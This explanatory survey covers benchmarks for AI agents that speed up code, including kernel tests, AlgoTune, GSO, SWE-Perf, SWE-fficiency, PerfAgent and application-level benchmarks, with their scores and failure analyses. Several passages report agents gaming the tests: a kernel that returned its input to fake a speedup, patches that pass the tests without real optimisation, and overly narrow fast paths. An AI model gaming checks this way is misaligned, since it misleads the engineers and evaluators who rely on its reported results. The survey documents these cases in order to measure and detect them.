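| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32×, 34% | 0.62×, 55% | 0.59×, 24% |

On Level 2, most of the fall in measured speedup came from a faster baseline. Turning on TF32 lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it only a little further, to 0.85×. Since the kernels were the same, the first drop means that TF32 made PyTorch about 1.9 times faster on those tasks. The hidden tests mattered more on Level 1, where they removed false speedups, such as one from a kernel that returned its input.

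A model's kernels can be useful even if their average speedup is below 1×. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 65% of the Level 2 tasks, but its average was low because the slowdowns outweighed the speedups. An engineer could keep PyTorch wherever it was faster and use the model's kernels elsewhere. The test also didn't let models run and revise their code. Doing so had doubled R1's Level 2 score in 2025, so an agent that can measure its own kernels should do better than these figures suggest.

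The TF32 baseline is also the right comparison only for users who can accept slightly less precise arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues say the loss of precision is negligible for neural networks. KernelBench's rounding tolerance already allows a model's kernels to use TF32, and comparing such a kernel with full-precision PyTorch credits the model with a speedup that comes from the hardware.

### Hardware limits and production workloads

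A benchmark can compare a kernel's running time with the shortest time the chip could physically achieve, rather than with a baseline program. Suppose a kernel has to move 6 gigabytes of data on a GPU that can move 3,000 gigabytes per second. It needs at least 2 milliseconds, even if the arithmetic takes only 1 millisecond and happens at the same time. A kernel that does this work in 4 milliseconds runs at half the maximum speed, whether its speedup is 2× over a baseline of 8 milliseconds or 5× over one of 20.

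*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, takes this approach. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the hardware limit. The paper criticises KernelBench because a model can beat the PyTorch baseline without using the newest hardware features, and because tasks based on networks such as VGG and BERT are out of date. Its own tasks are groups of operations from real model architectures. A hardware limit still depends on what calculation the evaluator assumes is necessary. For the diagonal matrix, a limit based on a full matrix multiplication would be far too lenient.

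Other successors try to make their tasks more like commercial workloads. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) finds that neither KernelBench nor SOL-ExecBench samples its tasks from production systems or weights them by importance. If one operation accounts for a third of a company's GPU time and another for a thousandth, a benchmark that counts them equally can rank models in the wrong order for that company. Its developers plan to update their own benchmark's tasks as production workloads change, and to keep the old versions so that others can reproduce results.

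*FastKernels* (2026) arranges tasks in a hierarchy from basic operations to complete models, because engineers build production software by combining kernels. It reports measurable effects from combining them, so a language model's results on separate operations don't fully predict the speed of a system built from those operations. KernelBench cannot isolate such effects because its three levels contain unrelated tasks.

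### AlgoTune and library functions

*AlgoTune* (2025) applies a similar test to general numerical software. Its 154 tasks include compressing files with gzip, encrypting data, decomposing matrices and solving optimisation problems. Each task's baseline implementation uses a popular library, such as SciPy or scikit-learn. The model works in a harness called AlgoTuner, where it can edit its code, profile it and check it against tests until it uses up a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the harness keeps the fastest correct version.

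The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speedups. By March 2026, the highest scores on *AlgoTune*'s leaderboard were as follows.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.05× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.02× |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.85× |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.83× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.77× |
| o4-mini | 1.72× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.70× |
| GPT-5 | 1.67× |

The models' abilities probably differ more than these scores do. If a model left half the tasks unchanged and made the other half infinitely fast, its harmonic mean would still be only 2×. To score much higher, a model has to speed up nearly every task, including those where the library is already close to the best possible speed. The fixed budget also favours models that use little of it on each attempt, which may be why o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5. The list predates the strongest models of late 2026.

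The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune* entry in a database of benchmark results lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. The database converts each result to a pass or a fail and counts a speedup of exactly 1× as a pass, so a model that made no improvement could pass, whereas it would get no credit under fast_1.

*AlgoTune* reports that models mostly found surface-level speedups and did not discover novel algorithms. A program can still become much faster without a new algorithm, because general-purpose libraries do work that a specialised program can skip. CVXPY, for example, lets users write an optimisation problem in almost ordinary mathematical notation, then translates it for a separate solver. Suppose the translation takes 6 milliseconds and solving takes 4. A program that calls the solver directly would be 2.5 times as fast with the same algorithm. On a larger problem, where solving takes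 400 milliseconds and the translation still takes 6, it would be less than 2% faster.

This sort of gain is useful to someone who runs many small problems, but it comes largely from avoiding the overhead of a library's convenience features. A library baseline usually has a good algorithm, chosen by experts, which is difficult to improve on. But its code is written for general use, so it carries overhead that a model can remove on a particular task.

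### Speed tasks as a test of AI research ability

AI developers have used kernel and training-speed tasks to judge whether a model could accelerate AI research. If a model can make training take less computing time, a laboratory can run more experiments with the same chips. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, listed tasks that included optimising kernels, training a small language model and writing a compiler.

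Later models achieved very large speedups on such tasks. On one of them, Claude Mythos 5 made the training of a small model 69.61 times faster, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, an overview of that release. The starting program therefore ran at less than 1.5% of the speed it could have reached. No laboratory would run a large training job with code that inefficient, so the result does not mean that Mythos 5 could make Anthropic's own training 70 times faster.

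Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks agents on a version of a public competition to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, where lower results are better. Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, reached 2,726 and closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting result and a target. Judging by the published percentages, the starting result was about 3,290 and the target about 2,600. Fable 5's improvement was therefore about 17%, or a factor of 1.2, yet it was far ahead of Claude Opus 5, which closed 53.6% of the gap. The factor of 1.2 cannot be ranked against the 69.61× because they come from different tasks, and each depends mainly on how much room for improvement the starting program left.

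Anthropic no longer uses its older tasks to judge whether a new model is closer to replacing researchers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains that recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of them. A test that every new model passes cannot show whether the latest one has come closer.

Its main replacement, CoBench, measures diagnosis instead of speed. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5.

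METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the same competition. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks. In tests of open-ended research and conceptual argument, it performed below expert level. METR concluded that the model was especially strong where success has a clear numerical measure and feedback is plentiful. Code optimisation fits that description unusually well because an agent can time every change. Choosing a worthwhile experiment or interpreting an unclear result gives much less feedback, so a high score on speed tasks probably overstates how much a model can help with the rest of research.

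Evaluators estimate that wider effect from the pace of work inside the company. One of Anthropic's criteria is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI research and development, and in September it concluded that AI had not. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November METR estimated an acceleration of about 1.9×, and possibly up to 3×. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. METR's estimate covers a whole research organisation, where a 1.9× speedup has a much larger practical effect than it would on a single kernel.

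### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's test for hiring performance engineers allows a direct comparison of models and people. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how Hume designed the test and why he had to replace it. More than 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024. They received a program that walks through many decision trees and had to make it run faster on an imaginary AI chip, which Hume simulated in Python. The chip can apply one instruction to many numbers at once, run several instructions in the same cycle and, in the original version, divide work between cores. The starting program used none of these features.

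Anyone who understood the chip would get a large speedup over that program. Hume instead reports the number of clock cycles a solution needs, which means the same thing whatever the starting program was. The simulator also avoids the timing noise of a real machine.

Claude Opus 4 did better than almost all candidates within the original four-hour limit. Hume then made the problem harder and shortened the limit to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result. Anthropic publicly released a version of the test with these results, where fewer cycles are better.

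| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in Anthropic's test harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in that harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

In its best run, with more time and a better harness, the same model cut the cycle count by 24% from the casual session. The best human solution with unlimited time was still substantially faster than any of these results. The comparison dates from when Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model, and much stronger models have appeared since.

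During one session, Opus 4.5 stopped because it had concluded, as most candidates did, that memory speed made further progress impossible. When Hume told the model what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the obstacle. A known target can therefore be a valuable hint that the search is worth continuing, but an engineer working on new code usually doesn't have one.

Hume also tried a problem that required rearranging data without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 avoided the rearrangement by transposing the entire computation, an approach he had not considered. This goes beyond the surface-level changes that AlgoTune describes, although Hume suspects that the model's training data contained many related examples. People could still beat Opus 4.5 on his eventual replacement, which uses small puzzles with an unusual, very limited set of instructions.

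### How weak baselines inflate speedups

If a strong baseline is five times faster than a weak one, a program that is 10% faster than the strong baseline will be 5.5 times faster than the weak one, though most of that speedup comes from work someone else has already done.

GPT-5.5's measured speedups vary widely between benchmarks. In PERFOPT-Bench, Cui and colleagues gave agents correct but deliberately inefficient code, with faults such as poor compiler settings or data badly arranged in memory. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.2× in one harness and 9.2× in another, compared with 1.43× over default PyTorch and 0.88× over PyTorch with TF32. The PERFOPT-Bench figures are higher partly because the agents could measure and revise their work over long sessions, and also because they had faults to fix that were much easier to spot.

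The starting code matters within PERFOPT-Bench too. Four combinations of model and harness, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all sped up the code by 1.1× to 1.3× on a task called build performance. The same four achieved speedups of 11× to 18× on a database query engine, because it had more waste to remove.

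## Matching an expert's speedup in a real repository

A benchmark designer who deliberately writes slow code also decides how much it can be sped up. Researchers can avoid this by using slow code that an engineer later made faster in a real project. Such cases are easy to find in open-source projects, because a project's repository records each change to the code as a commit, and anyone can restore the code as it stood before a given commit.

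To turn a past optimisation into a task, researchers search a repository's history for a commit that made the code faster. They restore the code from just before that commit, then find or write a workload on which the old and new versions clearly differ in speed. The agent receives the old code and has to speed it up without seeing the engineer's commit, which serves as the reference patch. This patch shows that a speedup was possible and sets the target.

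Three benchmarks work this way. All draw mainly on Python libraries for science and data analysis, such as NumPy (for arrays of numbers) and pandas (for tables).

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 from 10 codebases | 140 from 9 repositories | 498 from 9 repositories |
| Workload | Generated performance tests | The project's existing unit tests | A script written by hand |
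| What the agent receives | One of the performance tests | Names of functions to speed up | The workload script |
| Correctness tests | Comparison with the original's output | The same unit tests | The project's tests that cover the expert's change |
| Score | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speedup | Average share of running time saved | Agent's speedup divided by the expert's, combined by harmonic mean |

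### GSO

To build GSO, Shetty and colleagues had a language model pick out commits that looked like performance work from their code changes, messages and linked discussions. The model then identified the high-level functions each commit affected and wrote performance tests that call them. One test has llama.cpp, a program for running language models, answer prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers ran the tests on the code before and after each commit, kept the commits that gave significant gains on several tests, and removed weak or unreproducible tasks by hand.

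NumPy and pandas supply 70 of the 102 tasks. The expert commits average 108 lines, and about 60% of them change code in languages other than Python, mostly C. Python is slow at repetitive work on individual numbers, so these libraries do their heaviest calculations in compiled languages behind a Python interface.

The agent has three hours and sees only one performance test. Shetty and colleagues tell it in the prompt not to over-optimise for that test's inputs, and they use further hidden tests to check. They compare the agent's version with the expert's across all *n* tests:

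*S* = *n* / (sum over the tests of agent's time / expert's time)

*S* is the harmonic mean of the agent's speedups over the expert's version. The agent succeeds if *S* is at least 0.95 and the output is correct on every test. For example, an agent might match the expert's speed on four tests but take three times as long on the fifth, because its improvement works only for certain inputs. Then *S* is 5/(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3), or about 0.71, and the agent fails.

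The main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in a single attempt. There is no partial credit, so an agent that reaches a 9× speedup where the expert reached 10× scores zero on that task.

### SWE-Perf

There is no need to generate new tests if a project's own unit tests, which are short checks of individual functions, already run faster after the expert's change. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Perf*, searched for such cases among 102,241 pull requests, proposed changes that other programmers review before they join a project. After filtering these, they ran the unit tests on the code before and after each change and looked for tests whose running time fell by more than 30%. They found 1,696 candidates, but only 140 showed a stable gain when measured more closely.

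For the closer measurement, the team ran each test 20 times on both versions and discarded outliers. They then shortened all the old running times by 1% and used a statistical test to check whether these were still significantly longer than the new ones. If so, they tried 2%, then 3%, and so on until the difference was no longer significant. The measured gain is the last percentage that passed, which is the largest gain the timings support. If a test used to take about 10 seconds and now takes about 8, the measured gain might be 17% instead of 20%, depending on how much the timings vary.

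The gain for a task is the average over its unit tests, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks:

score = (sum over the tasks of average gain per test) / (number of tasks)

The experts' own patches score 10.85%, far below the 30% required at the earlier stage. This is partly because the final measure is conservative. Selecting tests from three runs probably also favoured those that happened to run quickly on the new version.

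He and colleagues offer an easier and a harder setting. In the easier one, the model receives the functions that the expert edited and the files containing them. In the harder one, an agent has the whole repository but is told only which functions the unit tests call, and the slow code may lie several calls deeper. Neither setting reveals the tests, because a model that saw them could remove all the code that the tests do not use.

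However, unit tests make poor workloads. Those in SWE-Perf originally took 0.28 seconds on average, and Chen and colleagues found that many of the gains are so small that they disappear on other machines. Each task has only about eight tests, which are also the only check on correctness, so a patch could break other parts of the library without losing any points.

### SWE-fficiency

Ma and colleagues also started from pull requests. They kept those that mentioned performance, changed the structure of the code and did not change its tests, since a change to the tests often means the program's behaviour has changed. At least one existing test had to run the code that the expert edited. The researchers then read each pull request and wrote a workload script that showed the improvement. They kept the task if the expert's patch shortened the running time by more than twice the standard deviation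 of the measurements.

Writing 498 scripts by hand took a lot of work, so the team tested whether a language model could do it. The expert's patch showed no significant gain on 47% of the workloads that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, and the handwritten script showed a larger gain on 76% of the tasks. GSO relies on generated tests but discards commits without a measurable gain, so poorly generated tests mostly reduce the number of tasks it can include.

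The agent receives the workload and the whole codebase and must work out which of the project's tests are relevant. On average, about 54,000 tests cover the expert's change, compared with about eight that check correctness in SWE-Perf.

Each task's score is the speedup ratio, the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the patch fails a test, it counts as if the agent had left the code unchanged, so the ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. No ratio can fall below 0.001. The overall score for *N* tasks is the harmonic mean:

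score = *N* / (sum over the tasks of 1 / speedup ratio)

A score of 1 means that an agent matches the experts. Agents can score above 1, so the benchmark could still distinguish between them after they had overtaken human engineers, whereas a percentage of tasks solved cannot exceed 100%.

### One task under all three rules

In one pandas task from SWE-fficiency, the slow operation compares the values in a column. The old code converted the results into a slow, general-purpose format before producing the list of true and false values. The expert avoided this conversion and made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a shortcut for columns with no missing values and made the workload 2.3 times faster.

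This fails under GSO's rule, because the agent would have needed a speedup of at least 19.5×. In SWE-Perf it would count as saving up to 57% of the running time, compared with 95% for the expert. In SWE-fficiency it scores 2.3/20.5, or 0.11. If the patch had broken a test, it would have scored zero in GSO and SWE-Perf, and 1/20.5, or 0.05, in SWE-fficiency.

On another pandas task, which converts a column into a Python dictionary, GPT-5 mini achieved a 1.98× speedup, beating the expert's 1.38×. The table shows how the two patches would score if they came from the same agent. It applies each rule to a single workload and ignores timing noise.

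| Task | Expert | Agent | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing values | 20.5× | 2.3× | Failure | 57% (expert 95%) | 0.11 |
| Converting to a dictionary | 1.38× | 1.98× | Success | 49% (expert 28%) | 1.43 |
| Both tasks | | | 50% | 53% (expert 61%) | 0.21 |

This agent's SWE-fficiency score is only 0.21, even though it beats the expert on one of two tasks and saves most of the running time on average. The harmonic mean gives most of the weight to the first task, where the agent fell far behind. An agent can therefore lose most of its score by missing a few very large speedups.

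### Scores since May 2025

GSO has the clearest record of progress.

| Date of the record | Model | Opt@1, not adjusted for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best of six models at launch | under 5% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 40.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |

Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's update on the results. The Stanford AIMS Lab compiled the July figures from the official results of Shetty and colleagues. Its table appears to leave out tasks with no recorded result, which raises some models' percentages. It lists GPT-5.2 at 32.2%, for example, but the model's official score was 27.5%. Opus 4.7's 44.1% is 45 of all 102 tasks, only three more than Opus 4.6 solved. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after this table.

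The GSO leaderboard has a hack-adjusted column, which removes successes that a detector classes as cheating. Shetty and Jain (2025) introduced the detector because some patches passed every test without a real optimisation. The adjustment can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, so 44.1% is an upper limit on the share of tasks that Opus 4.7 solved without cheating in that run.

Better models probably account for most of the rise, since the public submissions that Chen and colleagues examined all used the same harness, OpenHands. Reasoning effort also matters. In the Stanford table, Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% in one entry and 42.4% in another marked high effort. When Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the top two places, GSO's developers noted that the newer models acted earlier, explored more alternatives and planned more before committing to a change.

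Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested on SWE-fficiency, at 0.225. It beat the expert on 43% of the tasks, and its score does not mean that it usually reached about a quarter of the expert's speedup. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the tasks but scored only 0.148. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, later listed MiniMax M3 at 0.348, but it lists no other model for this benchmark. None of these scores is adjusted for hacks, although the benchmark's harness blocks some known tricks.

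The published SWE-Perf scores are older and much lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved the best score, 2.26% in OpenHands, compared with the experts' 10.85%. It scored 0.41% in Agentless, a harness that follows a fixed sequence of steps rather than one set by the model.

### Where agents fall short

Many agents work on the wrong part of the code. Ma and colleagues divided each expert's speedup among the functions responsible for it and found that more than 68% of the total came from functions the agent never edited, even though agents edited the same files as the expert more than 55% of the time. Agents matched experts on tasks with short workloads and modest expert speedups but fell behind where the expert's speedup was large. The length of the expert's patch made little difference to how well agents did, which suggests that finding the right place to edit was harder than writing a lot of code.

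GSO describes a misdiagnosis by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to speed up a NumPy function for counting characters by splitting the work between processes. Starting the processes took more time than they saved, so the code became slower. After several failures, the model concluded that NumPy's text functions were already highly optimised, although an expert had managed to speed this one up.

The models of early 2025 usually failed even when given a correct diagnosis. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini plans based on the experts' patches, including which files to change and how, but its success rate with one attempt rose to only 5.7%. Low-level languages accounted for much of the remaining difficulty. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini matched the expert on 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and on 4.0% of the rest.

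In about 40% of cases where the expert had edited C or C++ files, o4-mini did not edit any. On one NumPy task, it read the C code that needed changing, then wrote a Python function to replace it, while the expert had rewritten the compiled code to use memory more efficiently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more willing to edit low-level code, but on an image-processing task its version read memory beyond the edge of the image and crashed.

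Agents also tend to make small, safe changes and stop. Shetty and colleagues saw this in nearly 30% of o4-mini's runs. Some agents merely added compiler options to a project that was already compiled with optimisation. Others wrote a fast path, which is a shortcut for particular inputs. On one pandas task, o4-mini replaced the date-formatting function with a version that was faster only for monthly dates in the default format. Fast paths can be good engineering when they cover common inputs, but GSO's hidden tests often exposed ones that were too narrow. SWE-fficiency times only the workload the agent has seen, so it is easier to overfit. *SWE-Opt* (2026) tries to reduce overfitting by timing several workloads per task.

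Agents usually stopped well before they reached their step limit. In GSO runs with a limit of at least 200 steps, 75% ended before step 100. In SWE-fficiency, agents that fell short of the expert typically stopped after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed. Ma and colleagues think the agents settled for the first measurable improvement. A possible explanation is that the agent never learns how fast the expert's version is in these benchmarks. In Anthropic's hiring test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution only after Hume told it what result was achievable. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer submissions, which often had a useful idea but did not develop it far enough.

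Some patches speed up the code but break it. Claude Opus 4.5's patches failed the correctness tests on 9% of SWE-fficiency tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed them on 40%.

Even the early models occasionally found a better solution than the expert. One GSO task was to count the frames in a multi-page image file. The original code loaded the frames one by one, and the expert added only a simple check. O4-mini instead followed the markers that show where each frame begins, without decompressing any images. The running time then grew in proportion to the number of frames rather than its square, and the test ran about 4.2 times faster.

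An agent may remember the expert's commit, just as it may remember a published solution to a contest problem. In 2025, Shetty and colleagues argued that scores were too low for this to be a serious concern, but that argument is weaker now that models solve over 40% of the tasks. Beating the expert, as o4-mini did on the image file, is still good evidence that a model did more than recall the commit.

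### What profiler feedback changed

If agents fail because they look in the wrong place and stop too soon, a better harness should help. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, tested this in July 2026 by building a harness with three additions:

- Before the agent starts, a profiler records which functions are running 100 times a second for ten seconds. A separate language-model call turns the record into a short summary of where the time goes. Python's standard profiler sees only Python functions, but this one also sees the compiled code underneath.
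- When the agent submits a patch, the harness rebuilds the project, measures the speedup and makes a new profile. It then asks the agent to continue, for up to five rounds, and keeps the fastest correct version.
- In each round, the harness runs the project tests that the patch affects and reports any failures to the agent.

On a NumPy task about replacing text in arrays, GPT-5.1 first wrote two fast paths, which brought the speedup to 1.40× and then 2.36×. The profile showed that much of the time still went to creating a separate object for every element of the array, which no change to the Python code could avoid. In the third round, GPT-5.1 wrote a dedicated routine in C and reached 5.56×. The next profile showed that this routine was measuring the length of every string unnecessarily, and removing that step in the fourth round gave 5.87×. A fifth attempt was slightly slower, so the new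 harness kept the fourth version. An agent without the harness stopped after its first fast path.

The team also tested the additions separately. The table shows the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 reached 95% of the expert's speedup, with detected hacks removed. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, scored here by GSO's rule.

| Set-up | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
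| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Repeated rounds with timing only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Repeated rounds with tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Repeated rounds with profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent, with tests and profiles | 39.2% | 74% |

On GSO, the repeated rounds alone produced half the gain over OpenHands, and adding profiles and tests together produced the other half. Test feedback without profiles gave a worse result than timing alone, possibly because it made the agent more cautious without showing it where a larger change would help. With both profiles and tests, the agent could attempt an ambitious change and repair what it broke. It edited low-level code on 48% of GSO tasks, compared with 31% in OpenHands, and its success rate on tasks that needed such code rose from 11.7% to 31.7%.

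Before adjustment for hacks, PerfAgent's GSO score was 44.1%, the same as Opus 4.7's. The match is only approximate because Deng and colleagues ran their tests on different machines, but it suggests that a good harness can make up for several months of progress in models. Making more attempts did not work as well. When the researchers ran OpenHands five times on each GSO task and used the hidden tests to pick the best patch, it succeeded on 26.5% of tasks and cost $11.01 per task, compared with $2.88 for PerfAgent.

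Just explaining in the prompt how to use the profiler raised the success rate on SWE-fficiency-Lite from 26% to 44%, but the rate on GSO fell from 19.6% to 16.7%. Only 12% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks have an expert patch with code outside Python, compared with 59% in GSO, so the agent may have been able to act on simpler profiles in SWE-fficiency-Lite. The benefit also depends on the model. PerfAgent raised the GSO score only from 3.9% to 5.9% with Kimi K2, an open model that often had trouble finding the relevant information in a profile.

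## Speeding up whole applications with no reference patch

A benchmark made from past commits can include only slow code that an engineer has already made faster, in a change that researchers can separate from other work. Such changes are rare in large systems. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, looked through more than 10,000 commits from 12 projects that use microservices (small programs that run separately and call one another over a network). Only 15 clearly made a whole system faster, and nine of those came from one family of projects.

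Researchers can instead specify what a program must compute and on which workload, then let the agent decide where and how to change the code. Without a reference patch, tasks no longer depend on what an engineer has already found, but the evaluators don't know how much faster the program could become. If an agent makes it only 5% faster, the agent may have missed a large improvement, or there may have been little room to improve.

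### Accelerate Bench

Liu and colleagues took their 32 tasks from supercomputing competitions, in which teams try to make scientific programs run faster. The programs include atmospheric models, genome assemblers and molecular simulators. The competition versions typically run for hours on many machines, so the researchers shrank each workload to run on four or eight processor cores.

An agent has eight hours per task and can change the source code, the algorithms, the compiler options and the supporting libraries. Its reward is the share of the baseline's running time that the final program saves in the private test, or zero if the program is wrong or no faster.

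The checks cover the whole application because tests of its parts can miss serious errors. In one task, a program generates text with a small language model, saves its state partway and resumes in a new process. Liu and colleagues wrote four faulty versions of this program, including one that skipped a generation step. All four passed the tests of a single component but failed the checks on the whole application.

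The researchers ran 16 agents once on each of the 32 tasks. Of the 512 resulting programs, 472 were correct, so the agents differed mainly in how much faster their programs ran. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on every task but scored below Kimi K3, which was correct on only 28. The table shows half of the agents.

| Agent | Average runtime saved | Geometric-mean speedup | Tasks at 1.25× or more | Tasks at 2× or more | Tasks at 10× or more |
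|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83× | 32 | 23 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94× | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42× | 25 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40× | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47× | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92× | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 2.13× | 16 | 11 | 3 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.76× | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Most of Sonnet's lead over Opus comes from three Opus runs that Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped after flagging them as cybersecurity or biology work. Claude Code normally passes a flagged request to an older Claude model and continues, but the evaluators' set-up sent every request to Opus, so the runs ended and counted as failures. If Opus had earned Sonnet's rewards on those three tasks, it would have scored 65.2%, which is 2.2 points behind Sonnet. Two runs of the same agent can easily differ by that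 much. Both Claude agents are well ahead of most other agents, but no agent below them has a statistically clear lead over the next.

It is also hard to judge how much a program can be improved without a reference. On seven tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark, none of 12 agents reached a 1.25× speedup. On the current version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached at least 1.25× on every task. The later tests used clearer instructions, corrected verifiers and different machines, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the earlier failures were poor evidence that the programs could not be improved.

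A reference written by an expert can also set the target too low. In one task, the baseline solves a large system of equations by repeated approximation. Several agents identified a regular structure in the equations that allows a direct solution. Liu and colleagues later wrote their own direct solver, which ran 21 to 22 times faster than the baseline. In the same test, a program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the lower-ranked models, ran about 26 times faster than the baseline. These speedups apply only to equations with that structure, so neither program is a general replacement for the original.

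### When one optimisation depends on another

In a whole application, the value of a change can depend on what else has changed. Liu and colleagues showed this with a program that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had optimised for QiboTN, which simulates quantum circuits. They switched two of the model's changes on and off. One sends more circuits to a fast simulator, and the other loads some large libraries only when the program needs them.

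| Fast simulator for more circuits | Libraries loaded only when needed | Running time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 77.0 s | 1× |
| No | Yes | 76.0 s | 1.01× |
| Yes | No | 50.9 s | 1.51× |
| Yes | Yes | 8.0 s | 9.6× |

Loading the libraries later speeds up the program by about 6.4× once the fast simulator is in use, but by only 1.01× on its own. If the two changes were independent, their combined speedup would be 1.51 × 1.01, or about 1.5×. The ordinary simulation method needs the libraries, so delaying them saves almost nothing, while the fast simulator lets the program skip loading them altogether. An agent that tried the changes one at a time and dropped any with no visible benefit could therefore discard the later loading before adding the simulator that makes it useful.

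Build and runtime settings can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues ran one version of GROMACS, a molecular simulator, under four combinations of settings without changing its source code. They turned vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, on or off, and ran the program with one thread or four.

| | One thread | Four threads |
|---|---|---|
| Vector instructions off | 0.29× | 0.99× |
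| Vector instructions on | 0.71× | 2.12× |

The benefits of the two settings nearly multiply, unlike those of the QiboTN changes. But an agent that switched on vector instructions and tested with one thread would see a slowdown, because the baseline already uses four. More threads can also slow a program down. In a fluid simulation called Palabos, an agent's program took 1.5 seconds with four threads and 11 minutes with the default setting, which counted all 192 processors of the host machine instead of the few the task could use.

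To estimate how common such dependencies are, the researchers examined a random sample from 480 runs by five agents on the earlier version. They estimate that in 52% of the runs (95% interval 41% to 63%), tool output showed that an optimisation's speed or correctness depended on the settings or on which code the program executed.

Agents tuned the compiler or build in only 40 of 476 final programs. Not tuning them was usually reasonable, because when Liu and colleagues tried a fixed recipe of stronger compiler options, vector instructions and thread settings on the current tasks, only GROMACS became more than 1.25 times faster. Its speedup of 2.23× was slightly more than GPT-6 Astra achieved on that task in any of three runs. On eight other tasks, the strongest compiler options changed the numerical results enough to fail the tests.

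### Applications with planted faults

Tasks can also be made without searching for old commits, by deliberately slowing a program down. Cui and colleagues built PERFOPT-Bench this way, largely by automation. A language model listed more than 180 kinds of performance problem, adapted open-source C programs and inserted such problems into them. A pilot agent then tried the tasks, and the model made the easy ones harder until the pilot solved about 45% of them. An expert chose 12 of the roughly 28 that remained. The programs include a database, a climate model and a text-search engine, with a median length of about 15,000 lines. A private optimised version of each program showed that the task was feasible, but the score depends only on the speedup over the baseline.

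None of the seven combinations of model and harness won more than four tasks.

| Model and harness | Tasks won (ties shared) | Geometric-mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 4 | 9.2× |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 4 | 8.2× |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenCode | 2.5 | 7.4× |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 1.5 | 6.7× |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 0 | 9.9× |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenCode | 0 | 5.7× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 0 | 3.1× |

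GLM-5.1 has the highest average without winning any task because two of its results are missing. Cui and colleagues audited the results for shortcuts and left a blank where no valid result remained. GLM-5.1's blanks are on the two tasks where the other agents gained least. Claude Opus 4.7, in the same harness, averaged 10.3× on the ten tasks for which GLM-5.1 has a result.

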